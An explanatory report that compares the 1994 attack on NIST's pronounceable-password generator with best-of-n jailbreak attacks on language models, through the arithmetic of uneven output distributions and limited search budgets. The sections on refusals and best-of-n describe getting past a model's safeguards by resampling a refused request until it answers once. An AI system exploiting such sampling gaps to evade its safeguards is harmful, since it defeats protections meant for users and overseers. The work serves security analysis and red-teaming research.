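# Uneven output distributions and small search budgets: the 1994 attack on pronounceable passwords compared with best-of-n attacks on language models

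## What do a password generator and a language model have in common?

A pronounceable-password generator is a program that makes random passwords that people can say aloud and so remember. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made one such program a federal standard in October 1993. NIST's *Automated Password Generator (APG)* (1993) describes how the program picks letters and letter pairs at random, rejects any that would break the rules of pronunciation, and joins the rest into syllables. A year later, *New Attack on Some Random Pron. Pass. Generators* (Ganesan, 1994), a message to several computing mailing lists, announced an attack that Ganesan had worked out with Chris Davies, a colleague at the telephone company Bell Atlantic. The generator produced some passwords far more often than others, so a short search would open several accounts on a shared system.

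A language model is a program that continues a text. A user gives it a text, called a prompt, and the program builds a reply partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, but chance also affects whether a model declines. A user who keeps asking may therefore eventually get an answer that the model rarely gives.

Both programs choose their outputs at random, but some outputs are more likely than others. This report examines what an attacker can achieve against such programs with a limited number of tries. No publication appears to have compared the two before, so the comparison rests on arithmetic and on what researchers have established about each case separately.

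### Uneven chances and limited tries

The *output distribution* of a generator or model is the probability of each output it can produce. A fair die has a uniform distribution because each face has a probability of one sixth. Suppose someone loads the die so that a six comes up half the time and each of the other faces one time in ten. The die can still show the same six faces, but its distribution is now non-uniform. It also shows *concentration*, because half of the probability lies on one sixth of the possible outputs.

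A *search budget* is the number of guesses or attempts that an attacker can make. Time, money or a limit imposed by the system may set it. Suppose someone rolls the die under a cup and a guesser may name two faces. The guesser wins one time in three with the fair die, but 60% of the time with the loaded die by naming the six and any other face. With six guesses, the guesser always wins with either die, so the loading matters only when the budget is too small to cover every outcome.

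If the player instead rolls the loaded die and wins as soon as a one appears, the loading works against the player, because it lowers the chance of a one on each roll from one in six to one in ten. The player still wins within ten rolls about 65% of the time. An attacker who guesses passwords is like the guesser with the cup, because the generator drew the passwords before the attack began. Someone who repeats a request to a language model is like the player who keeps rolling until the rare face appears.

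### How a system stores passwords

A computer can check passwords by storing a hash of each one instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes therefore has to guess passwords, hash each guess, and look for a match.

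With plain hashing, equal passwords have equal hashes, so the thief can hash each guess once and compare the result with every account in the file. A *salt* prevents this. It is a random value that the system picks for each account, mixes into the password before hashing, and stores beside the hash. The salt doesn't have to be secret. If 100 accounts have 100 different salts, testing one word against all of them takes 100 hash computations instead of one. When the thief attacks a single account, the salt doesn't make each guess take more computation, but it does make any table of hashes prepared in advance useless.

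Current US guidelines require both measures for services that verify passwords centrally. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* calls for a salt of at least 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so two accounts seldom share one. It also calls for a hashing scheme with a cost factor, a setting that makes every hash slower to compute. The delay hardly affects an honest login, which needs only one hash, but a thief testing a billion words faces it a billion times.

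The attacker's budget depends mainly on where the guessing takes place. At a login screen, the system that guards the account can count failed guesses, and the same guidelines require it to limit them. A thief with a stolen password file can guess offline, on hardware they choose, where no system counts the failures. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the speed of offline guessing as many billions of hashes per second, and concludes that a password must be orders of magnitude more complex to withstand it than to withstand guessing at the login screen. The same password from the same generator can therefore be adequate against guessing at a login screen and far too weak against offline guessing.

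The same NIST document notes that central stores of passwords particularly attract attackers who would accept any user's account. An *any-account attack* succeeds if it opens any one of many accounts, rather than one the attacker chose beforehand.

### How a language model produces a reply

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), a paper on using computation efficiently, defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to distributions over responses. A language model therefore has a separate output distribution for every prompt, called its *conditional distribution* given that prompt, whereas the password generator has only one.

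A language model builds each reply one token at a time, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe in *The Token Not Taken*. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are up to 50,000^20, or about 9.5 × 10^93, sequences of twenty tokens, so nobody can list the whole distribution over replies. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Because each draw depends on the earlier ones, one unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the reply.

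The conversion from scores to probabilities has an adjustable setting, the *temperature*, usually written T. A token with score z receives a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Hydari and Iqbal work through a customer-service program that has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
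|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Under this rule even the worst-scoring token keeps some probability, because the exponential function is never zero. Many decoders, however, keep only the most likely tokens, set the probability of the rest to zero and rescale. This matters for rare replies because repeated sampling can eventually produce a reply with a small probability, but not one with a probability of zero.

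As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder gets closer to always taking the top-scoring token, and a system that offers a temperature of exactly zero usually does just that. Hydari and Iqbal explain that such a system may still give different replies to the same prompt. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculation. If two tokens are nearly tied, this change can swap their order, and the replies differ from that point on.

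### Refusals and jailbreaks

A *refusal* is a reply that declines the request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a *jailbreak* as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and bring out content it would normally refuse to provide. NIST's glossary of attacks on machine-learning systems (2025) defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack that the system's own user makes through ordinary queries, intending to get around restrictions on the output.

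These definitions differ on the case that matters here, a person who sends the same plain request fifty times, hoping the model will answer once. This person intends to get round the restriction but has not crafted a prompt. NIST's wording covers the case, but Maple and colleagues' definition does only if read loosely. Their word "normally" is still apt, because a refusal may be only the most probable outcome for a model that samples its replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can refuse a request on one draw and answer the identical request on another.

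### Two meanings of "best-of-n"

Researchers use the phrase "best-of-n" for two procedures, and it is easy to read a result about one as a result about the other.

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model by drawing n replies to one prompt, rating each with a scoring rule, and showing the user the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this leaves the model unchanged, and notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques, spending extra computation on a single query. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes best-of-n sampling as a Monte Carlo search, which uses random draws to look for a high-scoring output. It also warns that if the scoring rule has flaws, a larger n makes it easier to find replies that exploit them.

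A *best-of-n attack* makes up to n attempts to get a model to fulfil a request it should refuse. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes an attacker who keeps sampling prompts until one produces a harmful response or the budget runs out. "Best" is a misnomer, because the attacker doesn't rank the replies. The attacker only needs to recognise a success, and each failure just uses up one attempt.

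Best-of-n sampling and the best-of-n attack are formally similar. If the scoring rule gives 1 to a harmful reply and 0 to any other, the best of n drafts scores 1 exactly when at least one attempt has succeeded. In practice, the two differ in who samples, why, and what they measure. For best-of-n sampling, the quantity of interest is the quality of the top reply, while for the attack it is the probability of at least one success. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* notes that each further draft improves the top reply by less.

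### The chance of at least one success

That probability follows from a short calculation, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out for repeated attempts by language models. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one has succeeded, so

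P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When np is small, the result is close to np, which is the average number of successes in n tries. For a success probability of one in a hundred:

| Tries (n) | 1 − (1 − p)^n | np |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |

The shortcut np overestimates the chance of at least one success because a run with two successes counts twice in the average but only once as a run that succeeded. When p is one in a hundred, such runs are rare at ten tries and the error is slight, but at a hundred tries they are common and np is useless as a probability. The exact probability never reaches 100%, and it takes 69 tries to pass 50% and 299 to pass 95%.

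For a language model, p is the *per-attempt success probability* for one request, and it can differ greatly between requests. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate at n* (ASR@n), which is the share of a set of requests that yields a harmful answer within n attempts. Putting the set's average p into the formula gives the wrong ASR@n. Suppose p is 2% for half of the requests and zero for the other half. The average is 1%, which would suggest an ASR@n of 63.4% after a hundred attempts. The true figure is 43.4%, because requests with a p of zero never succeed.

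The same formula applies to passwords, but across accounts rather than guesses. Guesses at a single password are not independent, because a sensible attacker never tries the same word twice. The chance that a list of distinct words contains a given account's password is the sum of the probabilities of the words on the list, p. If the generator drew every user's password independently, an attacker who tries the whole list on n accounts opens at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A list that covers 1% of the probability has only a 1% chance of working against one chosen user, but on a system with 100 users it opens at least one account 63.4% of the time. The number of words needed to cover that 1% depends on how unevenly the generator spreads its probability.

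## Why did the generator produce some words far more often than others?

*A Random Word Generator for Pronounceable Passwords* (Gasser, 1975), a report for the US Air Force, described the program that NIST standardised in 1993. Morrie Gasser had written it at the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, for Multics, a system that let many users share one large computer. Multics users normally chose their own passwords, and many chose bad ones, such as a first name, a relative's name or a telephone number. The Air Force Data Services Center, which processed classified information on Multics, decided to assign passwords instead. Assigning them by hand was too much work, so the center planned to have a program print a new password at the user's terminal at every change.

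The words had to be hard to guess, but easy enough to remember that users wouldn't write them down. Gasser expected that making them hard to guess would be easy, because a program that generated words at random and could produce a very large number of them should be enough. Most of the design work therefore went into making the words look English. After building the program, Gasser tested this assumption by measuring the probabilities of individual words, and found large differences.

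### How the program built a word

The program builds words from 34 units: 25 single letters (every letter except q) and the nine pairs ch, gh, ph, rh, sh, th, wh, qu and ck. "Sh" has to be a unit, for example, because the s and h in "wash" make a single sound.

Two tables hold most of the rules. One records facts about single units, such as whether a unit is a vowel and whether it may begin a syllable. The other has an entry for each of the 34 × 34 = 1,156 ordered pairs of units, and each entry consists of yes-or-no answers to eight questions. The pair "fl" must begin its syllable and be followed by a vowel, so the only possible continuations are fla, fle, fli, flo, flu and fly. The pair "kp" may occur only where one syllable ends and another begins, and "hh" may not occur at all. The program itself contains a few general rules, including a limit of two vowels in a row (with exceptions for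 y) and a ban on using the same unit three times in a row.

Gasser wrote these rules largely by intuition. People who looked through a printout of 2,000 words, including "flecky", "droswen" and "cymshday", disagreed a good deal about which ones were pronounceable.

To make a word of a given length, the program works from left to right:

1. It draws a unit at random, using a fixed set of probabilities.
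2. It checks the unit against the tables and the units already in place.
3. If the rules forbid the unit, it discards that unit and draws another for the same position.
4. If the rules allow the unit, it adds the unit to the word and moves on to the next position.

The program removes an accepted unit only by discarding the whole word and starting again. It does this after 100 failed draws at a single position, to avoid getting stuck. Gasser's test runs almost never reached that limit.

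### Unequal draws and repeated draws

Gasser gives two reasons why the words are not equally probable. One is that the program draws some letters and letter pairs more often than others. It draws "e" with a probability of 5.7%, "a" with 4.7%, "h" with 2.8% and "qu" with only 0.5%, in rough imitation of English. When only a vowel will do, it saves time by drawing from a separate list of vowels, in which "e" has a probability of 25% and "y" about 8%.

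The other reason is the redrawing in step 3. When the program discards a forbidden unit and tries again, it in effect divides each allowed unit's probability by the total for all the allowed units, so that the new probabilities add up to one. This is called *renormalisation*, and it makes each allowed unit more likely. In Gasser's example, the only units allowed at some position are "e", with a probability of .057, and "a", with .047. The probability that the next unit is "e" is then .057/(.057 + .047), or about 55%, even though "e" accounts for less than 6% of all draws.

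The probability of a whole word is the product of such fractions, one for each unit:

P(word) = p₁/A₁ × p₂/A₂ × … × pₖ/Aₖ

Here p₁ is the probability of drawing the word's first unit, A₁ is the total probability of the units that the rules allow in first place, and so on through the word's k units. Each A depends on the units already chosen. When the rules allow nearly every unit, A is close to one and the next unit keeps roughly its original, small probability, but when they allow only a few, A is small and each of those units becomes much more likely.

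Gasser's documentation includes a test run on the word "fish" that lists the forbidden units at each position, so the whole calculation can be reconstructed:

| Unit | What the rules allow at this position | Probability in a free draw | Probability after renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | everything except x and ck | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| i | only a, e, i, l, o, r and u | 4.7% | 15.6% |
| sh | everything except i, rh, wh and qu | 0.9% | 1.0% |

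Multiplying the exact values in the last column gives 6.04 × 10⁻⁵, which agrees with the program's printed figure. About one in 16,550 requests for a four-letter word therefore produces "fish". The rules forbid little at the first and third positions, so the probabilities there barely change. After "f", however, the rules allow only seven units, which more than triples the probability of "i".

Redrawing would skew the output even if each draw gave every letter an equal chance. For example, a generator of two-letter words might choose k or t as the first letter with equal probability, then draw the second letter evenly from a list of nine, redrawing it whenever the rules forbid the result. If the rules allow all nine letters after t but only one after k, the generator can make ten words. The single word beginning with k has a probability of 50%, while the nine beginning with t have about 5.6%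 each.

The generator could instead draw both letters before checking the rules, then discard both and start again if the pair broke one. There are 18 possible pairs, all equally likely, and the rules forbid eight of them. The ten that remain are still equally likely, so each would have a probability of 10%. A guesser with one try would then win 10% of the time instead of 50%, even though the rules and the list of possible words are the same as before.

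When the generator draws a forbidden second letter after a k, redrawing only that letter keeps the k, so the attempt always ends in the single permitted word that begins with k. Most attempts that begin with k never reach the output if the generator discards the whole word instead. Discarding whole words replaces the separate totals A₁, A₂ and so on in the formula with one total that is the same for every word. Dividing every probability by the same number leaves their proportions unchanged, so a generator needs both even draws and whole-word rejection to make all its words equally likely.

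### Why the likeliest words begin with "qu" or "squ"

A word's probability depends on which units the rules allow after one another, as well as on how often the program draws each unit. "E" and "t" are both among the units it draws most often, but Gasser found that "heehee" is almost twice as probable as "teetee". The program draws "h" less often than "t", but the rules allow fewer units after "h", so each allowed unit gains more probability when the program redraws a rejected one.

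"Quequo" is about ten times as probable as "teetee", even though "qu" comes up only once in 211 draws. The rules allow only a, e, i and o after "qu", and "e" follows it with a probability of 29%. "Qu" also fills two letters with one draw, so "quequo" consists of four units (qu, e, qu, o) and "teetee" of six. The probability of "quequo" is therefore a product of four fractions instead of six. Every fraction is below one, so a word with fewer units tends to be more probable, and in this case the effect is large enough to outweigh the rarity of "qu".

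For these reasons Gasser could not find the likeliest word by calculation. A modified version of the program reported the probability of any word it received, and Gasser used it to try out promising candidates by hand. These were the best at each length:

| Letters | Word | Probability | One in | Multiple of an even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | quethe | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 408,000 | about 45 |
| 7 | squequo | 1.64 × 10⁻⁷ | 6,098,000 | no estimate |
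| 8 | queshquo | 2.19 × 10⁻⁸ | 45,662,000 | about 121 |
| 10 | queshquesh | 1.81 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,525,000,000 | about 300 |

The last column, which is not in Gasser's table, compares each word's probability with what it would be if all words of that length were equally likely. The comparison uses Gasser's estimates of the number of words of each length, which do not include seven letters.

Gasser presents the four words as guesses and notes that other words may tie with them. For example, "queshqua" and "queshqui" should be just as likely as "queshquo", because the program draws a, i and o with equal probability and the tables apply the same rules to them after "qu". A more thorough search could have found a more likely word but could not have lowered the maximum, so any error in the table would understate the unevenness.

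The multiples rise with length because a longer word has more positions at which its probability can increase relative to the average. Extra letters still make the likeliest word much harder to guess, but not in proportion to the number of words. Going from six letters to ten multiplies the number of words by about 90,000 but makes the likeliest word only about 13,500 times rarer.

### Measuring the whole distribution

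To estimate the number of possible words, Gasser had a computer produce 100,000 eight-letter strings, with every letter equally likely at each position, and tested each string against the rules. Of these, 2,653 (2.65%) passed, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, eight-letter strings, so the password space contains about 5.54 billion words. If the generator produced them all equally often, each would have a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

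Gasser then used the same 2,653 words to measure the distribution. Because every word had been equally likely to be drawn, the sample represented the password space fairly, including words that the generator would hardly ever produce. A sample of the generator's own output would have contained too many of its most common words. Gasser calculated the probability of each word in the sample, ranked the words from most to least probable, and plotted them as a curve in which each one stood for about two million words of the full set. The area under the curve is the sum of all the probabilities, so it should be exactly one. It came to 1.006, which suggests that the curve was about right overall.

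The area under the curve up to any rank m is the combined probability of the m most likely words, which is also the chance of finding a particular user's password by guessing those words. Gasser pointed out that a reader could measure this on the graph, but didn't work out any examples. The sample shows well how most of the probability is spread, but it is a poor guide to a short search because its first point is at about the two-millionth word, far beyond the first few thousand that an attacker would try. The curve to the left of that point is an extrapolation towards "queshquo", and Gasser admitted that this extrapolation had no sound mathematical basis.

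Gasser recognized in the report that a billion possible words are no protection if one of them comes up half the time, because an attacker would try that word first. But his analysis assumed that the attacker wanted one particular user's password. The 1994 attack targeted any account, so it needed a different calculation that also included the number of users.

Whether one in 46 million is too likely depends on what a system needs. Gasser compared it with a rule that several systems of the time followed, under which no password should be more probable than a string of six random letters. Such a string has a probability of 1/26⁶, or 3.24 × 10⁻⁹, and "queshquo" is about seven times as likely. The generator failed the rule because its distribution was uneven. It could make 18 times as many eight-letter words as there are six-letter strings, so it would have met the rule easily if all its words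 had been equally likely.

The choice of length made the distribution more uneven. By default, the Multics command chose lengths of six, seven and eight letters equally often. About 18 million six-letter words therefore shared a third of the probability, while 5.54 billion eight-letter words shared another third, so the average six-letter word was some 300 times as likely as the average eight-letter one. Under this setting, "quethe" has a third of the probability listed in the table, or about one in 1.2 million, which is some 250 times the limit set by the six-letter rule. Gasser remarked that once a system allows six-letter words, the most likely longer ones hardly matter.

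### Gasser's remedy

Gasser concluded that the algorithm produces "a highly asymmetric distribution", in which some words are many orders of magnitude more probable than others, and warned that this might make the program unsuitable for passwords. One possible fix was to change the tables. For example, removing all the two-letter units would lower the probability of the most likely word, but it would also reduce the total number of words. The effect of any change was hard to predict, and there was no easy way to find out afterward which word had become the most likely.

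The better fix was to discard whole words, as in the toy example. The program draws eight letters, with every letter of the alphabet equally likely each time, and tests the complete string. If the string breaks a rule, the program discards it and draws eight new letters. Every legal string is then equally likely, so the only unknown is the number of legal strings, which a simple sampling run can estimate.

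With this method, the program needs about 37 tries on average to find a legal eight-letter word, since 2.65% of eight-letter strings are legal. It was only about ten times slower than the ordinary method, however, taking about 0.10 seconds per word instead of 0.01. An illegal string usually breaks a rule within its first few letters, so the program can abandon it early, and the ordinary method also spends time on units it later discards. Longer words need more tries, and Gasser's estimates imply about 17 for a six-letter word and almost 90 for a ten-letter one.

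Gasser wrote this version as an option that users could switch on. Its documentation states that without the option some words are more probable than others. It also states that the option shrinks the set of possible words by at most 10% and that the letter q never appears. With the option on, none of the four words in the table above could occur.

A tenth of a second seems a short wait for a password that someone may keep for months. Gasser worried more about the delay if an installation also tightened the rules to make the words easier to pronounce. Rules that allowed only one in 18 of the existing words would still have satisfied the six-letter rule, but finding each word would have taken up to several seconds, which some installations might not have accepted.

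### What the federal standard took over

NIST's standard took effect in March 1994, and NIST withdrew it on 19 October 2015. It applied to every federal department that required computer-generated pronounceable passwords. The standard derives from a C version of Gasser's program, uses his tables of units and pairs, and cites the 1975 report.

The main change was to the source of random numbers. The C version had used standard Unix functions, which NIST replaced with a routine based on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the government had adopted in 1977. The routine encrypts the user's old password, or any other text the user types in, with a key derived partly from the date and time. It then adds up the first three bytes of the result, divides the sum by the number of options, and uses the remainder to choose one.

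A good cipher makes it hard to predict which unit the program will draw next, but it does not affect how often the program draws each unit in the long run or what the program does after drawing a forbidden one. Both causes of the unevenness arise after the program receives the random number, so even perfect random numbers would not have removed it.

The code in Appendix A of the standard still draws units unequally. It picks one of 211 entries in a list, so a unit that fills more entries comes up more often. The unit "a" fills ten entries, "e" fills twelve and "qu" fills one, which gives the same probabilities as in 1975. According to a comment in the code, the aim is to approximate how often the 34 units occur in English.

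The 1993 federal code also redraws, in a somewhat different way. It builds a word syllable by syllable and, like Gasser's program, replaces a forbidden unit with a new draw for the same position. Unlike Gasser's program, it can also discard a whole syllable that breaks a rule, and it restarts the word after too many failed attempts. It therefore sometimes discards units it has already accepted, so the probabilities Gasser calculated for particular words need not hold exactly for this code. NIST published no probabilities of its own. The code also chooses word lengths evenly between five and eight letters, unless the user sets a single length.

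NIST did publish the size of the password space: about 18 million words of six letters, 5.7 billion of eight and 1.6 trillion of ten. It gave no source for these totals, but they fit Gasser's estimates, and 5.7 billion is within his margin of error. The standard calls the password space very large and advises users to choose a space "commensurate with the level of security required".

The text of the standard never mentions that some words are more likely than others. It comes closest in a remark, taken almost word for word from the 1975 report, that the distribution of legal units is different at every position in a word. Gasser went on to calculate the probabilities of whole words, but NIST did not. The standard also neither mentions nor includes the version that makes all words equally likely. The printed code does contain a separate routine that draws strings of letters evenly. Testing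 those strings for pronounceability would have turned the routine into Gasser's remedy, but no part of the program does this.

In another comment in the code, the programmers explained that they had changed Gasser's algorithm as little as possible so that it could produce as many combinations as possible "(and thus keep the words random)". They seem to have assumed that a large number of possible words would make the output random, an assumption that Gasser had started from and then tested. An agency that relied on the standard alone would have put the chance of guessing an eight-letter password on the first try at one in 5.7 billion. By Gasser's figures for the original program, an attacker who guessed "queshquo" first had a one in 46 million chance of being right.

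## How did a short search open several accounts?

Gasser had measured how hard it was to guess one particular user's password. Ravi Ganesan and Chris Davies instead calculated how much searching it would take to open any account on a shared system. Ganesan announced the result on 29 September 1994, six months after the federal standard took effect. *A New Attack on Random Pronounceable Password Generators* (Ganesan and Davies, 1994) presented it in full at a conference in Baltimore that October. NIST, which had standardised the generator, published the paper in its *Proceedings of the 17th National Computer Security Conference* (1994).

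The attack takes place offline, so the attacker needs something to check guesses against. Ganesan's later patent, *Method and system for generating pronounceable security passwords*, describes the possible sources. Unix systems used each password to encrypt a string of zeros and stored the results in a file that many people could usually read. With Kerberos, a protocol for proving a user's identity across a network, an attacker could ask a server for material encrypted with users' passwords, or record it by eavesdropping.

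Ganesan argued in the same patent that designers should plan for an attacker who would accept any account, because that aim was more common. A system that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who wants a particular account, but the reverse isn't true.

### Buckets of passwords

Ganesan and Davies pictured the password space as a large bucket of K passwords, which anyone can divide into smaller buckets. When all passwords are equally likely, the expected share of users with a password from a bucket of b passwords is b/K. In the toy generator of two-letter words described earlier, the words beginning with k make up only a tenth of the password space, but the generator produces them half the time, so an attacker would search that bucket first.

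In the federal standard, Ganesan and Davies found a bucket with only 0.22% of the passwords that they expected to serve about 5% of the users. The patent explains that each of the generator's 34 units stands for one bucket, and that the share of users who receive a password from it depends on how often the generator draws that unit. Ganesan measured the sizes of the buckets by sorting a sample of passwords from the even version of Gasser's generator. Eight buckets turned out to be very small: r, t, x, gh, sh, th, qu and ck. The generator seldom draws most of these units, so few users have passwords from their buckets. The useful ones for an attacker were r and t, which are small but common:

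| Bucket | Share of all passwords | Number of eight-letter passwords | Expected share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.31% | about 17.7 million | slightly under 5% |
| t | 0.22% | about 12.5 million | slightly under 5% |

Given these figures, the paper's abstract seems to combine numbers from two different buckets. It gives a bucket of 0.22% and then a search of "less than 18 million passwords", but 0.22% of 5.7 billion is only 12.5 million. The search of 18 million fits the r bucket.

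A word contains several units, and neither the abstract nor the patent explains which one decides its bucket. The natural reading is that the first unit does, but then the t bucket is surprisingly small. According to Gasser, eight units can follow a t at the start of a word and only six can follow an h, so at least as many words should begin with t as with h. Yet Ganesan lists t, but not h, among the very small buckets.

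The published sizes are at least possible. If 5% of the probability falls on 12.5 million words, their average probability is 4 × 10⁻⁹, less than a fifth of what Gasser calculated for "queshquo". But this only shows that the bucket's average is below Gasser's highest known value. The calculations below use the published shares without checking them further. If the buckets were larger, concentration would give a smaller advantage.

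### Eighteen million guesses against 100 accounts

Ganesan and Davies concluded that an attacker who wanted any five accounts on a 100-user system would need fewer than 18 million guesses, although NIST had put the number of possible passwords at 5.7 billion. If each user has a 5% chance of receiving a password from the bucket, searching the whole bucket will open 100 × 0.05 = 5 accounts on average. The chance of opening at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

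The search opens five accounts on average. If the generator draws each user's password independently, the search opens at least five 56% of the time. An attacker who needed five accounts could search the r and t buckets together. These hold about 30 million passwords, or about half a percent of the password space, but would include the passwords of close to 10% of the users. Searching both raises the chance of opening at least five accounts to about 97%.

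With an even generator, 18 million guesses would cover 0.32% of the probability, because they would cover 0.32% of the passwords. Comparing the two generators against one account and against 100 separates the effect of having many targets from the effect of concentration:

| Result of 18 million guesses | Even generator | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening one chosen account | 0.32% | 5% |
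| Average number opened out of 100 | 0.32 | 5 |
| Chance of opening at least one of 100 | 27% | 99.4% |

Attacking 100 accounts instead of one multiplies the average number opened by 100, whichever generator the system uses. The generator's uneven output multiplies it by another 16. To open an average of five accounts with an even generator, the attacker would have to search 285 million passwords (5% of the password space) instead of 18 million.

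Ganesan recognised that having many users makes a system easier to attack, even when the generator's passwords are evenly distributed. According to the patent, only about 0.3% of users would have a password from one of these small buckets with the even version of Gasser's generator, but a limited search could still lead to a break-in. Ganesan's follow-up patent, *Programmed computer for generating pronounceable security passwords*, gives the general rule that an attacker trying to open any one account on a system with N users needs to search about 1/N as many passwords as on a system with one user.

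Ganesan's examples range from a minicomputer with 50 users to a Kerberos server with several thousand. On a network with 3,000 users, 18 million guesses would open nine or ten accounts on average if every password were equally likely. With the federal standard's generator, they would open about 150, or roughly 16 times as many. Making every password equally likely would remove that difference, but a large organisation would still need a larger password space than a small one to be equally safe.

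### The Sandia generator

The announcement's main example was a different generator, which Sandia, a US national laboratory, distributed with its version of the Kerberos V5 code. The generator had 25 templates, such as one that alternates consonants and vowels for seven letters. It chose a template with equal probability, then chose a seven-letter word that fitted it, and inserted a random digit or letter somewhere in the word to make eight characters.

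The templates together allowed 71,213,792 seven-letter words, or about 14.5 billion passwords with the extra character. The smallest template allowed only 135,800 words, or about 27 million passwords. Because the program chose every template equally often, 4% of users got a password from this one, even though it held only 0.19% of the passwords. Its passwords were therefore about 21 times as likely as they would have been if the program had chosen every password equally often.

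This program chose with equal probability between groups of very different sizes, so the words in the smallest group were the most likely. That choice was enough to make the probabilities uneven, even without redrawing forbidden letters. The toy generator has the same flaw when it chooses k or t with equal probability.

According to the announcement, an attacker could "with very high probability" guess one user's password on a 100-user system after searching 3.5 million passwords. This overstates the probability, because the patent gives slightly less than 3.5 million as the average search for one account. That average appears to come from dividing half the bucket by the four users expected to have passwords in it (27 million ÷ 2 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.4 million).

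Halving is correct when the attacker is looking for a single password, which on average lies halfway through the bucket, but not when the attacker needs only the first of several. Four passwords placed at random divide the bucket into five gaps that are equal on average, so the attacker finds the first password after searching about a fifth of the bucket, or 5.4 million guesses. The patent's figure for the federal standard, 1.6 million guesses for one account, is too low for the same reason. With four users in the 12.5-million-word bucket, the average would be 2.5 million.

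The chances can also be calculated directly:

| Passwords searched in the smallest template | Chance of opening at least one of 100 accounts |
|---|---|
| 3.5 million | about 41% |
| 4.7 million | about 50% |
| 27 million (all of them) | about 98% |

To be nearly certain of success, the attacker therefore needed several times more guesses than the announcement suggested. The conclusion barely changes, because even the full 27 million guesses are less than one five-hundredth of the 14.5 billion one would expect from the size of the password space.

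These calculations assume that users took whatever password the program gave them. In practice, the program showed each user several passwords and asked them to pick one. Ganesan suspected that users' preferences would narrow the choice further, but knew of no study that had measured this. He also judged that a third generator, from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, had the same weakness because it chose letters according to how often they follow one another in English, but he gave no figures for it.

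### Was a particular account any less safe?

Ganesan wrote in the announcement that the attack "will NOT allow the attacker to gain any advantage" against a particular account. The abstract more cautiously calls the size of the password space "a fairly good security parameter" when the attacker wants one account. The table for the federal standard contradicts the stronger statement. After 18 million guesses, an attacker has a 5% chance of opening a chosen account, compared with 0.32% if the generator produced every password with equal probability. Each user faces the same 16-fold increase in risk, whether the attacker is after that user's account or any account.

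An attacker could exploit this by guessing the most probable passwords first, as Gasser had pointed out in 1975. A short search may not open a particular account, since 95% of users have passwords outside the bucket. An attacker who needs that account must be prepared to search the rest of the password space.

Ganesan's statement is closer to the truth for the average length of a search that continues until it succeeds. With an even generator, an attacker would need 2.85 billion guesses on average to find one chosen password among 5.7 billion. If the attacker instead exploits the uneven generator by searching the r bucket first, then tries the remaining passwords in no particular order, the average falls only to about 2.72 billion, or 5% fewer guesses, because the password isn't in the bucket in 19 cases out of 20. Trying the remaining passwords in order of probability, as Gasser described,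 would lower the average further.

An attacker with a limited budget, however, has to stop when the guesses run out, so the relevant figure is the chance of success before then. Concentrating probability on some passwords raises that chance from the first guess. If the attacker has a 5% chance of opening any given account, having 100 possible targets makes it nearly certain that at least one will open.

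### What salting changed

The figures so far assume unsalted hashes, but Unix systems of the time used a salt with 4,096 possible values, so the announcement multiplied the size of the search by 4,096. For the Sandia generator, that turns 3.5 million guesses into about 14.3 billion hash computations, a level of protection that Ganesan thought some administrators "might be willing to live with".

An administrator might have expected an attacker to need about 59 trillion computations, enough to try all 14.5 billion possible passwords with each of the 4,096 salts. The weakness in the generator cancelled nearly all of the benefit of salting, because an attacker needed only about as many computations as a search of all the passwords would have taken without salt.

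The factor of 4,096 applies when the attacker prepares hashes for every possible salt in advance. An attacker who already has the password file needs only the salts that appear in it, and a file with 100 accounts contains at most 100 salts. Testing 3.5 million words against all of them takes up to 350 million hash computations, compared with 14.3 billion for all 4,096 salts. Ganesan acknowledged in the patent that the right multiplier depends on the details of the attack, and that an attacker with enough storage could reduce it by preparing hashes beforehand.

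If every account has its own salt, trying 18 million words on each of 100 accounts takes 1.8 billion computations and, with the federal standard, opens five accounts on average. If the generator produced every password equally often, the same number of computations would open 0.32 accounts on average, however the attacker divided them among the accounts. Salting prevents the attacker from testing many accounts with one computation, but the uneven distribution still lets the search open 16 times as many accounts.

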